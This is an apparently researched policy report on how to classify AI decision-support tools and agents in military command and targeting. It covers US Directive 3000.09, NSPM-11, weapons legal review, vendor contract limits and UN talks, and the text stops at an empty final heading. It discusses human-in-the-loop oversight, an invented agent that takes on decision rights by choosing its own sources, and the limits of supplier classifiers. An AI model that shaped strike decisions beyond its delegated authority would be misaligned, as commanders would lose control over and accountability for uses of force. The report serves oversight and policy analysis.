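# Agentic and non-agentic AI decision support in military command: how to classify tools and limit their use

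## What decision support, command and AI agents are

Military decision support is software that helps commanders and their staffs work out what is happening and what they might do about it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 1970s, when such programs relied on intricate decision trees. Machine learning later replaced some hand-written rules with patterns learned from data, and developers have since added language models to draft briefings and answer questions. The term "AI decision support system" now means a system that analyses data and offers commanders or staff information, rankings or recommendations, while a person formally decides.

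Some of the newest tools are AI agents, which choose and carry out several steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) launched Agent Network, a project in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. But governments wrote most of their rules on military autonomy, including the department's Directive 3000.09, with weapons in mind. Officials now have to decide which analytical tools count as agentic (having the properties of an agent to some degree) and what commanders may do with them.

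### Command and staff work

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as the situation changes. They point out that the definition does not specify who performs each function. An analyst can therefore describe software taking over part of the work without first settling whether doctrine permits it.

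Commanders do this through a staff. In an American joint headquarters, which combines several services, separate directorates handle intelligence, current operations, logistics and future plans, and a military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, trace this arrangement to a Napoleonic model some 200 years old and consider it too slow for modern war. According to The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of guides to Army doctrine, a staff using the US Army's planning method analyses the mission, develops and compares several courses of action (candidate plans), helps to select the best and writes the order.

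Suppose a commander must stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river. Intelligence officers report, from drone video and intercepted radio traffic, that bridging vehicles are gathering in a wood beside a village. The planners offer three courses of action: strike the vehicles tonight, wait and strike the crossing site, or send troops to hold the near bank. The lawyer points out that one of the proposed weapons would reach the nearest houses. The commander chooses to wait, the operations staff writes an order naming units, times and limits, and an artillery battery fires at dawn when the vehicles reach the water. The commander makes one decision, using information and options that several other people have already selected.

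A good order also states its purpose, which here is to prevent the crossing. The purpose is the core of what soldiers call the commander's intent. Under what the U.S. Army calls mission command, orders focus on the purpose of an operation and leave much of the method to subordinates, who may take the initiative within that intent. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, calls for the same initiative from airmen who lose contact with higher headquarters. If the vehicles turn up two kilometres downstream, a battery commander who knows the purpose can see at once that the written plan no longer serves it.

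An AI agent is only partly comparable to a trusted subordinate. People who build agents also like to give them a goal and leave out the method, but a subordinate has training, shares the commander's understanding of the situation and answers personally for what follows. A written goal gives a program none of these.

### The steps of targeting

Most of the attention to military AI has focused on targeting, which is part of staff work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on the subject, defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the right response to them. In the manual, a target is something considered for possible action, so an object can appear on a target list long before anyone has decided to strike it.

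Targeting is either deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targeting deals with targets known early enough to plan for. Its main product in the air force is the air tasking order, which assigns a day's missions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the standard cycle for producing an order and starting to execute it at 72 hours. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for that process. The manual divides it into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which in plainer terms means finding a target, identifying it, nominating it, approving an attack, striking and assessing the result.

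Software is now used in every one of these steps. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, say the main difference in scope is that an autonomous weapon works only during a mission, whereas decision support can begin much earlier and continue afterwards. Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI targeting platform, covers most of the sequence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a user selecting a detected target, comparing aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, ordering the attack and watching its effects on the same system. Probasco's earlier history of the platform, *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), covers the approval stage.

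| Step | What people do | Where software enters |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Intelligence staff direct sensors and look for possible targets | CSIS describes computer vision, which labels objects in images, marking possible targets in live drone video |
| Identify | Analysts confirm what the object is, locate it precisely and keep track of it | Software puts radar, imagery and intercepted signals on one map |
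| Nominate | Staff propose a person or object for attack and explain how attacking it serves the commander's aims | Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists that software builds by comparing a person's habits with those of suspects |
| Approve | Operations staff check the target against guidance and law; a commander or delegate decides | Software ranks weapons and aircraft and, in Probasco's account, supports the request through the chain of command |
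| Strike | Units receive the order, confirm the target again and fire | After human approval, Maven transmits target data and fire orders to artillery units, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| Assess | Analysts estimate the damage and may recommend another strike | Software stores damage assessments and can help to produce them |

The formal decision comes late in this sequence. In deliberate targeting, the commander receives a draft list and may approve it, with or without changes, or reject it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want each target to come with the nominating unit's reasoning, but if software did the ranking, that reasoning may be little more than a score. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case in *AI Decision Support Systems* in which agents combine intercepts, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, and a second request produces strike options.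 A person authorises the attack, but the system has already shaped the options that person chooses from.

### Four kinds of tool

Decision support can describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, and very different kinds of software can do each. The differences are easiest to see if an analyst at the river headquarters asks four of these tools roughly the same question: where are the enemy's bridging vehicles?

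A database query returns the records that match conditions the analyst typed, for example every sighting within ten kilometres of the river since yesterday. The same query on the same data gives the same answer. Records may be missing or wrong, but the analyst knows exactly what the search covered.

A statistical classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a category, and usually a score, to each image it receives. It cannot request a better image. No one writes the rule it applies, and the rule is hard to work out from the finished model. Testers can still measure how often it errs, provided their test images resemble those from the battlefield.

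A single-answer chatbot passes the analyst's question and any attached documents to a language model, which writes one reply and stops. The reply may summarize the documents well, but it may also contain a sighting that appears in none of them, and the chatbot cannot look the matter up.

An agent can take a broader request, such as finding out whether the enemy is preparing to cross. It searches and reads the sighting reports, finds a gap, queries the radio intercepts and perhaps asks for new drone footage before it writes its answer. Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey drew this contrast for American planners in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024). They distinguished ordinary language models, which depend on individual prompts, from agentic AI, which works through a series of tasks on its own. They wanted agents to help write courses of action and then to produce and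 distribute the resulting orders. Distributing an order is quite different from drafting one for someone to read first, because it sets units moving.

In their study of agentic systems, Richard and colleagues exclude narrow rule-based systems, classical machine learning and single-turn chatbots that retain no context. They also treat agency as a continuum, and other definitions draw the line between agentic and non-agentic systems elsewhere.

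### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Nothing further happens unless a person does something with the reply. Developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, and usually add three things.

Tools are functions that the model may request. The developer gives the model a list of them with a description of each, such as searching the intelligence reports, fetching an image or drafting a nomination. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Only the program accesses the database, using the permissions it has been given, so a permission can block an action that a written instruction to the model can only discourage.

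The developer then adds memory. The simplest form is a running record of the task, so that later steps can draw on earlier ones. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so an officer coming on duty starts with what the tool stored during the previous shift. This complicates testing because, as Richard and colleagues observe, an agent that retains information is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change to it.

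The last component of an agent is the control loop. After each result, the program calls the model again until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. With this loop, the model's outputs determine the number and order of steps. Because each result feeds into the next step, small variations build up, and the agent can consult different sources and reach different conclusions in two runs from the same starting point.

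Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels. The model interprets and reasons. The agent is the model together with its tools, memory and loop. The deployed system adds the other agents, the human operators and the organisation around them. The same model can run in a harmless chatbot and in an agent that sends messages to firing units, so a commander learns very little from the model's name. The configuration is more informative. It is the tool as somebody has set it up, with its model, data access, tools, memory, triggers and permissions.

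### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military autonomy use "loop" to mean the cycle of decision and action and a person's place in it, which is different from an agent's control loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the system's proposed action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the action.

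The American Patriot air defence missile can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop. Blanchard and Bruun explain that in manual mode the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages on its own. A crew that is watching and able to intervene is then on the loop. With a landmine, humans are out of the loop, although it contains no AI.

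These terms fit a single action better than a whole system. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, which places a person in the loop for that step. But an agent that helped to build the target list may have run thirty searches and discarded half of what it found without anyone's approval. Delegated authority is a useful term for whatever a tool may start, change or send without a person approving that step. An official who hears that a tool has "a human in the loop" should ask which step the person approves.

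### Why "analytical" does not mean "non-agentic"

A tool that only analyses can still be agentic, and even a simple, non-agentic tool can do a lot of harm.

In one of Richard and colleagues' invented scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships, aircraft and submarines for a group of warships. It decides for itself which radars, sonars and allied reports to query to fill gaps in that picture. It fires nothing and gives no orders, so it would ordinarily be called an analytical tool. But its choice of sources determines what information the commander has to reason with. Richard and colleagues treat this as a transfer of decision rights, which can happen without the organisation ever deciding on it.

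Non-agentic systems that act without approval are much older. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that in the 1980s the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system incorporated expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by people, and could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched them on. A headquarters could build a modest equivalent in an afternoon, such as a rule that sends a warning to every battery when radar reports an aircraft inside a given zone. The rule acts without approval, although it does not choose steps or pursue a goal. One product can contain elements of both kinds. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir data platform that, according to the company, sends automatic notifications based on users' own rules and also lets users ask questions in plain English.

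At a conference session summarised by the Asser Institute, the researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguished decision-making systems, which can be connected to the physical means of carrying out a decision, from decision-support systems, which form part of a longer chain of actions. Rule-makers can use this existing legal distinction to work out where to look for the power to act, but not to find out who chose the evidence. A ban on "agentic" tools would cover the warship agent but not the warning rule, and an exemption for "analytical" tools would allow the agent regardless of what it was free to search.

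Whoever is responsible for such a tool therefore has to start by describing its configuration, including the searches it may run unprompted and the messages it may send. They can then use that description to classify the tool, to write a restriction that covers the behaviour causing concern, and to review the classification and the restriction when somebody connects a new data source or grants a new permission.

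## Find the rules that already apply to the tool

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to most analytical tools, though an American legal adviser clearing a target-nomination tool will normally read it first because officials cite it whenever AI and the use of force come up together. The adviser then has to check the presidential memorandum that ordered the directive's revision, the department's AI principles and targeting doctrine, the law on reviewing weapons, and the supplier's contract. Several of these cover software that only advises, though the duties they impose are much weaker.

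### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest public version of a directive the Pentagon first issued in 2012. According to an article in Lawfare, the directive only determines when a system needs an extra review before development. It bans no weapon, though the article notes that people inside and outside the department believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise corrects news reports that American policy forbids lethal autonomous weapons.

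Whether a weapon needs the extra review depends on how the department classifies it. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if a human supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A formation of tanks that a drone has just found is a specific group. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a class, such as all tanks of a given model, is not semi-autonomous.

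Designers of both kinds must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department has not formally defined that phrase. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment. Tan reads the standard as requiring a calculation of risk based on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail, but not human approval of every shot. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where and for how long to switch on a system whose behaviour testers have established.

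Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, the reviewers verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engagements stay within the time and area the commander intended. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the set of targets requires new approval. The review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks on short notice, or weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

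The directive also has a list of exclusions, and most analytical tools fall under one of them.

| Tool or weapon | Position under the 2023 directive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Inside, autonomous, needs senior review | It selects targets from a class |
| Missile that homes on a vehicle an officer has picked | Inside, semi-autonomous, no senior review | An operator selected the individual target |
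| Display in an air defence system that cues and ranks aircraft for its crew | Inside, semi-autonomous, no senior review | The function belongs to a weapon system and the crew keeps the decision |
| Headquarters software that ranks targets for a staff | Outside | It is not a weapon system |
| Agent that redirects an unarmed surveillance drone | Outside | The exclusions include unarmed platforms |
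| Agent that breaks into an enemy network by itself | Outside | The exclusions include cyberspace capabilities |

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) highlights the directive's cyberspace exclusion. Unlike the other exclusions that matter here, it exempts tools that carry out attacks. An agent could choose a network, enter it and disable it without anyone's approval, and the directive would still not apply. Other rules govern cyber operations, but exclusion from 3000.09 does not show that a cyber agent is merely analytical.

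Headquarters software falls outside the directive because of the words "weapon system". The department's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system as one or more weapons, together with the related equipment, services, personnel and means of delivery needed to make them self-sufficient. A program that ranks bridging vehicles on a server and passes the list to a planner is not a weapon, and the artillery can fire without it. An adviser could still argue that targeting software is "related equipment". That argument gets stronger the more closely the software is connected to the weapon, and it would be hard to reject if the software sent fire orders straight to the guns. The directive contains no test for when a connected tool becomes part of the weapon.

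The department lists cueing possible targets to an operator, and ranking those the operator has selected, among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. Somewhat oddly, the directive does not apply when a headquarters platform does the same work for many weapons at once. The platform's owner then does not have to meet requirements that cover even a simple homing missile: realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, an interface that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the machine will, certified training for operators, renewed testing after changes, and a legal review.

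Connecting an exempt tool to a covered weapon does not bring any more scrutiny either. Suppose the software nominates a vehicle beside the village, an officer accepts the nomination within seconds, and a homing missile destroys the vehicle. The missile is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, and the software is not a weapon. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which is arguably what the software did. It sets no minimum for how much an operator must examine before the selection counts as the operator's own.

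The classification changes if somebody removes the approval step. The software and missile together could then select and engage targets without an operator, which would make them an autonomous weapon system. One permission setting can therefore move a tool from outside the directive into its strictest category. Combatant commanders, who lead American forces in a region or function, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a system in this way without the senior approvals.

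### Whether decision support belongs in the directive

In their memo for IAPS, an AI policy institute, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call the treatment of decision support a gap. They think it rests on the mistaken presumption that a tool leaves human judgment intact if it shapes a use of force without executing it. They argue that these tools produce recommendations faster than a staff under time pressure can independently verify them. An error from spoofed sensor data, an outdated record or a badly chosen training objective can therefore carry straight through to a strike, even though a person formally authorised it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the effective scope of oversight to narrow further as the tools improve.

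They propose adding four duties to the directive. The chain of command would name a specific person accountable for each engagement that involves AI target generation. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Units would keep logs and human-readable records of the system's reasoning, and lawyers would review decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare".

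Nobody seriously disputes the reading of the directive on which this proposal depends. It is harder to establish how often human approval fails, because that requires evidence about operators, not just a reading of the directive. The duty of careful review is also the least developed of the four. Without some measure of care, such as the time spent or the sources consulted, a unit could comply by adding a second approval button.

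Tan more modestly proposes that the Pentagon keep its definitions and clarify how they apply. One of Tan's examples concerns the specific target group. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then look for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it, or who is responsible if they attack something else by mistake. The other example is closer to decision support. Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and offer commanders courses of action. Tan cannot say where such systems fall under the present policy and wants the update to settle it. Tan also expects autonomy to spread across connected platforms, which would make any policy that covers only the weapon harder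 to apply.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the AI-enabled kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap completely, but the kill chain includes map displays, fuel tables and munitions databases, and somebody would have to decide which of them need a weapon's testing and review. Attaching duties to a function, such as proposing a target, looks more workable than widening the definition of "weapon", because the duties would cover tools that propose targets without also covering fuel tables. Of the four duties that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, only the legal review depends on how lawyers classify the software.

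### The June 2026 memorandum and the missing update

President Trump reopened the directive on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. The purpose clause refers to adopting "AI systems" that respect the chain of command, while the directive refers to weapon systems. This wording would give the drafters room to include decision support, but it does not require them to.

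As of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive was public, so there is no public text on whether the update will cover decision support. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), a report on a Washington hearing held on 16 September, still referred to the 2023 version. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's newest plans for autonomy without mentioning a revision. The planned command's mission concerns unmanned systems, so it does not obviously cover headquarters software.

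The department may have finished the update without releasing it. Trump ordered the secretary to issue the document but did not require its publication, and NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as having disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive. An adviser with access to internal issuances should check them before relying on the 2023 text. Anyone without that access has to work from that text and give its date.

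NSPM-11 applies directly to analytical tools, whether or not they are connected to weapons. Its assurance policy requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, because a tool could act first and still meet the definition if someone monitored it and could correct the result afterwards. That may be enough for a logistics forecast, but if a tool sends a message that makes a battery fire, nobody can take corrective action once the shell has left.

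The definition of the chain of command is more useful for limiting delegation. It describes a succession of individuals through which authority, direction and control pass towards a lawful objective. Software is not an individual, so on a plain reading an agent cannot be a link in the chain, and a commander could not give it authority as they would a deputy. The text does not specify which steps an agent may carry out on an individual's behalf. Its accountability clause is also narrower than its title suggests. The clause gives commanders obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention who answers for a mistaken strike.

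NSPM-11 also removed rules that had applied to decision support by rescinding National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. President Biden had issued that memorandum, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, in October 2024, together with a governance framework that listed prohibited and high-impact uses. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage before approving a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained people were responsible for the estimates. It also barred them from taking the human out of the loop for actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. It allowed high-impact uses, such as labelling a person a suspected terrorist, but required minimum practices that included risk assessment and realistic testing.

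The Biden framework therefore applied to tools according to their purpose, so an adviser could use it for a headquarters program without first proving that the program was a weapon. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC accuses the new memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights while speeding up deployment. Trump did order a replacement governance policy for AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. Until an adviser has that policy, the old list is a useful checklist but is not binding.

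### AI principles and targeting doctrine

The department's own AI principles do cover decision support, because they apply to AI capabilities in general. The department adopted them in 2020, and they require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel understand how a tool was developed and can audit its data sources. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A target-nomination tool whose users cannot find out which reports it searched has a traceability problem, whatever its status under 3000.09.

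These rules are weakly enforced. A 2021 memo set out six further tenets of responsible AI, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, reported on how developers follow them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are a memo and not a department instruction. The division that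 teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

Joint targeting doctrine applies more clearly, because it directly regulates target nomination. However, the current edition is unclassified but not public, and the newest public version dates from 2018. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, revealed that the Joint Staff had approved a revision in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes present practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop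 for critical operational decisions.

Such doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. A chapter about the future authorises nothing today, and an adviser should be wary of a programme office that cites it as permission. The chapter does indicate what the department's planners expect its tools to do in a few years, which helps an adviser judge how long a present classification will last.

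### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own directives. Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to review the acquisition or modification of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system for consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. A weapon that goes through senior review needs a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding.

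Whether advisory software can be a "means or method of warfare" is unsettled. Klaudia Klonowska, who separates decision-making from decision-support systems, argues in her work on Article 36 that states should review decision support as well. The treaty's wording supports her view, since "means" and "methods" must cover something that "weapon" does not. A practical argument for review is that a program that influences which buildings an army attacks probably affects the lawfulness of its attacks more than a new rifle does.

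However, reviewers have traditionally asked whether a weapon can be directed at a military objective and whether it causes superfluous injury. Software that produces a ranked list has no physical effect of its own, and its lawfulness depends heavily on the data staff give it and what they do with the list. A single review at purchase would also be of little use for an agent that retains information and receives new tools every few months. These are good reasons for a different kind of review, but much weaker reasons for having none.

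For the United States, the legal review that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want in the directive would settle the matter by policy, without agreement among states. A recent order moves the other way, though only for counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises the order, dated 28 September 2026. Lawyers should complete a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will escape extensive review. Sparing a passive sensor extensive review is sensible, but an office that applied the same logic to targeting software would have an obvious incentive to record its product as something other than a weapon.

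None of this changes the law that governs the attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander who works from a machine's ranked list still has all these duties. So an adviser who concludes that no weapons review is necessary should still record how the staff will verify a target nomination, and what evidence they will use that the tool did not select.

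### Supplier contracts

A contract can restrict a tool that no directive covers, since a supplier may attach conditions to the use of its model. On 9 January 2026, however, the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon's order also implied that the department would reassess its own earlier restraints.

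Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed two safeguards, one on fully autonomous weapons and one on mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with measures that Arms Control Today calls unprecedented, including designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts its access to defence work.

The two limits allowed almost all decision support. In a statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely, and said the company supported uses of Claude such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. A tool that ranks targets for an officer to approve breaches neither limit. Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time, and Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report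 based on The Washington Post, says American forces used it to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

The boundary was also unclear. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, considers Anthropic's position reasonable and agrees that language models are not suited to running autonomous weapons. But in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he objects to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what people mean by it. Using the department's own term would have provided a definition, but it would also have widened the boundary to include systems that a supervisor can override.

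OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department, faces a related difficulty. It relies partly on classifiers, programs that screen what users do with a model. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a source of The Verge who doubts that classifiers could confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before a strike, or that OpenAI could use them to block an action the government had determined to be legal. A supplier sees requests and replies but not what the officer does with them, so it can't easily police a promise of human approval, even one written into the contract.

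NSPM-11 further restricts the limits that suppliers can set. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also terminate contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The rule extends to subcontractors, so it covers a model developer whose product is built into another firm's platform. The modification clause helps anyone classifying a tool, because it entitles the government to know when the underlying model has materially changed.

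Two courts have reached different results on the supply-chain risk designations of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Both cases concern the government's treatment of a supplier, so neither ruling settles what a commander may do with a targeting tool, and a restriction that exists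 only in a vendor's terms of use is now unreliable.

### Britain's JSP 936 and the UN talks

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. A British adviser can therefore apply it to a target-ranking program without first deciding whether the program is part of a weapon. The directive requires project teams to apply the ministry's five ethical principles for AI throughout a system's life and to manage ethical risk in proportion to its seriousness. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer who is responsible for this.

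Britain is also a party to the First Additional Protocol, which makes Article 36 review a treaty obligation there. Its weapons policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. Because JSP 936 covers everything from payroll software to target nomination, it depends heavily on the team that first rates the risk, and a low rating for a tool that "only advises" could recreate the American gap. It is still the better starting point for decision support, because someone has to rate the risk and put their name to the rating.

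The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, do not cover most decision support. The working definition in the negotiators' 2025 draft describes an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. A program that only proposes a target does not engage it, but software could still come under the definition as one of the "technological components" if a state connected it to a weapon and nobody intervened between the two. Classification depends on the same two conditions under the American directive.

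One provision in the draft that delegates discussed in September 2026 would have come much closer to covering decision support. It required a person to verify a military target identified by AI before a strike, and decision-support tools put pressure on this human step. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also draws on The Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations had the provision removed, along with requirements that systems operate predictably and reliably. According to Главком, this happened in closed sessions over about 15 hours on the last day. Each of the two delegations had around ten lawyers, twice as many as others, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments.

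After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that states have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A text is therefore unlikely before late 2028. Unless the negotiators restore something like the verification clause, decisions about advisory software will remain with national ministries and the commanders who use it.

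## Choose the test for calling a tool agentic

Government definitions give little help to an official who has to record a tool as agentic or non-agentic. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (February 2026) explained the term to Congress using a definition from IBM, and cited a Defense Department information centre that knew of no official guidance specifically on agentic AI. IBM describes a system that can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision, which could also describe a homing missile. Congress has ordered a steering committee to develop policy on advanced AI, including agentic AI, but the committee's report is not due until 31 January 2027.

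How a tool works is the best basis for calling it "agentic". What it may do without approval is a better basis for restricting it, and the harm that would follow if it were wrong should decide how much scrutiny it gets. The stage of a decision it automates is useful mainly for describing it, and the supplier's label is useful only as a prompt to look more closely.

### The supplier's label

CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compares how leading technology firms and consultancies define AI agents, using seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration with people or other software, and perception of the surroundings. Autonomy is the only feature the firms agree an agent must have.

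Companies also disagree about what autonomy is. IBM and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describe a spectrum from simple reactive agents, which follow strict rules, to agents that change their behaviour based on past actions. IBM and OpenAI don't count chatbots as agents, but McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found the same disagreement between two of the largest developers. OpenAI defines agents by whether they independently complete tasks for a user, while Anthropic's definition covers systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that emails the same report to headquarters every Monday arguably meets OpenAI's wording, but it does not meet Anthropic's because no language model directs it.

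CSIS warns that vendors can mislabel tools in both directions, selling basic automation as an agent or marketing a powerful tool-using system as a simple assistant to avoid scrutiny. Very different products will satisfy a contract that asks only for "agentic capabilities". In *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the retired US Army colonel John Herrman complains that many military products sold as AI are really document-retrieval models or static dashboards "wrapped in the language of autonomy". Herrman co-founded a company that sells agentic planning software, and the essay promotes its products, so he has an interest in which products buyers count as agentic. His description of the market is still consistent with CSIS's warning.

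Understating a tool's agency is more dangerous than overstating it, because people are less likely to review a tool that sounds familiar. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) responds to a commercial proposal to turn databases from passive ledgers into "active reasoning engines". A headquarters that bought a database years ago could acquire something like an agent through an upgrade, while the name on the contract stays the same.

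A wrong label also confuses the people who use the tool. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do in response.

Labels are available on the first day and easy to check. CSIS recommends classifying every system that is either labelled agentic or deployed with agent-like features. That seems the right way to use labels, since a label can prompt a review but a tool should never be exempt from review because it lacks one.

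### How the tool works

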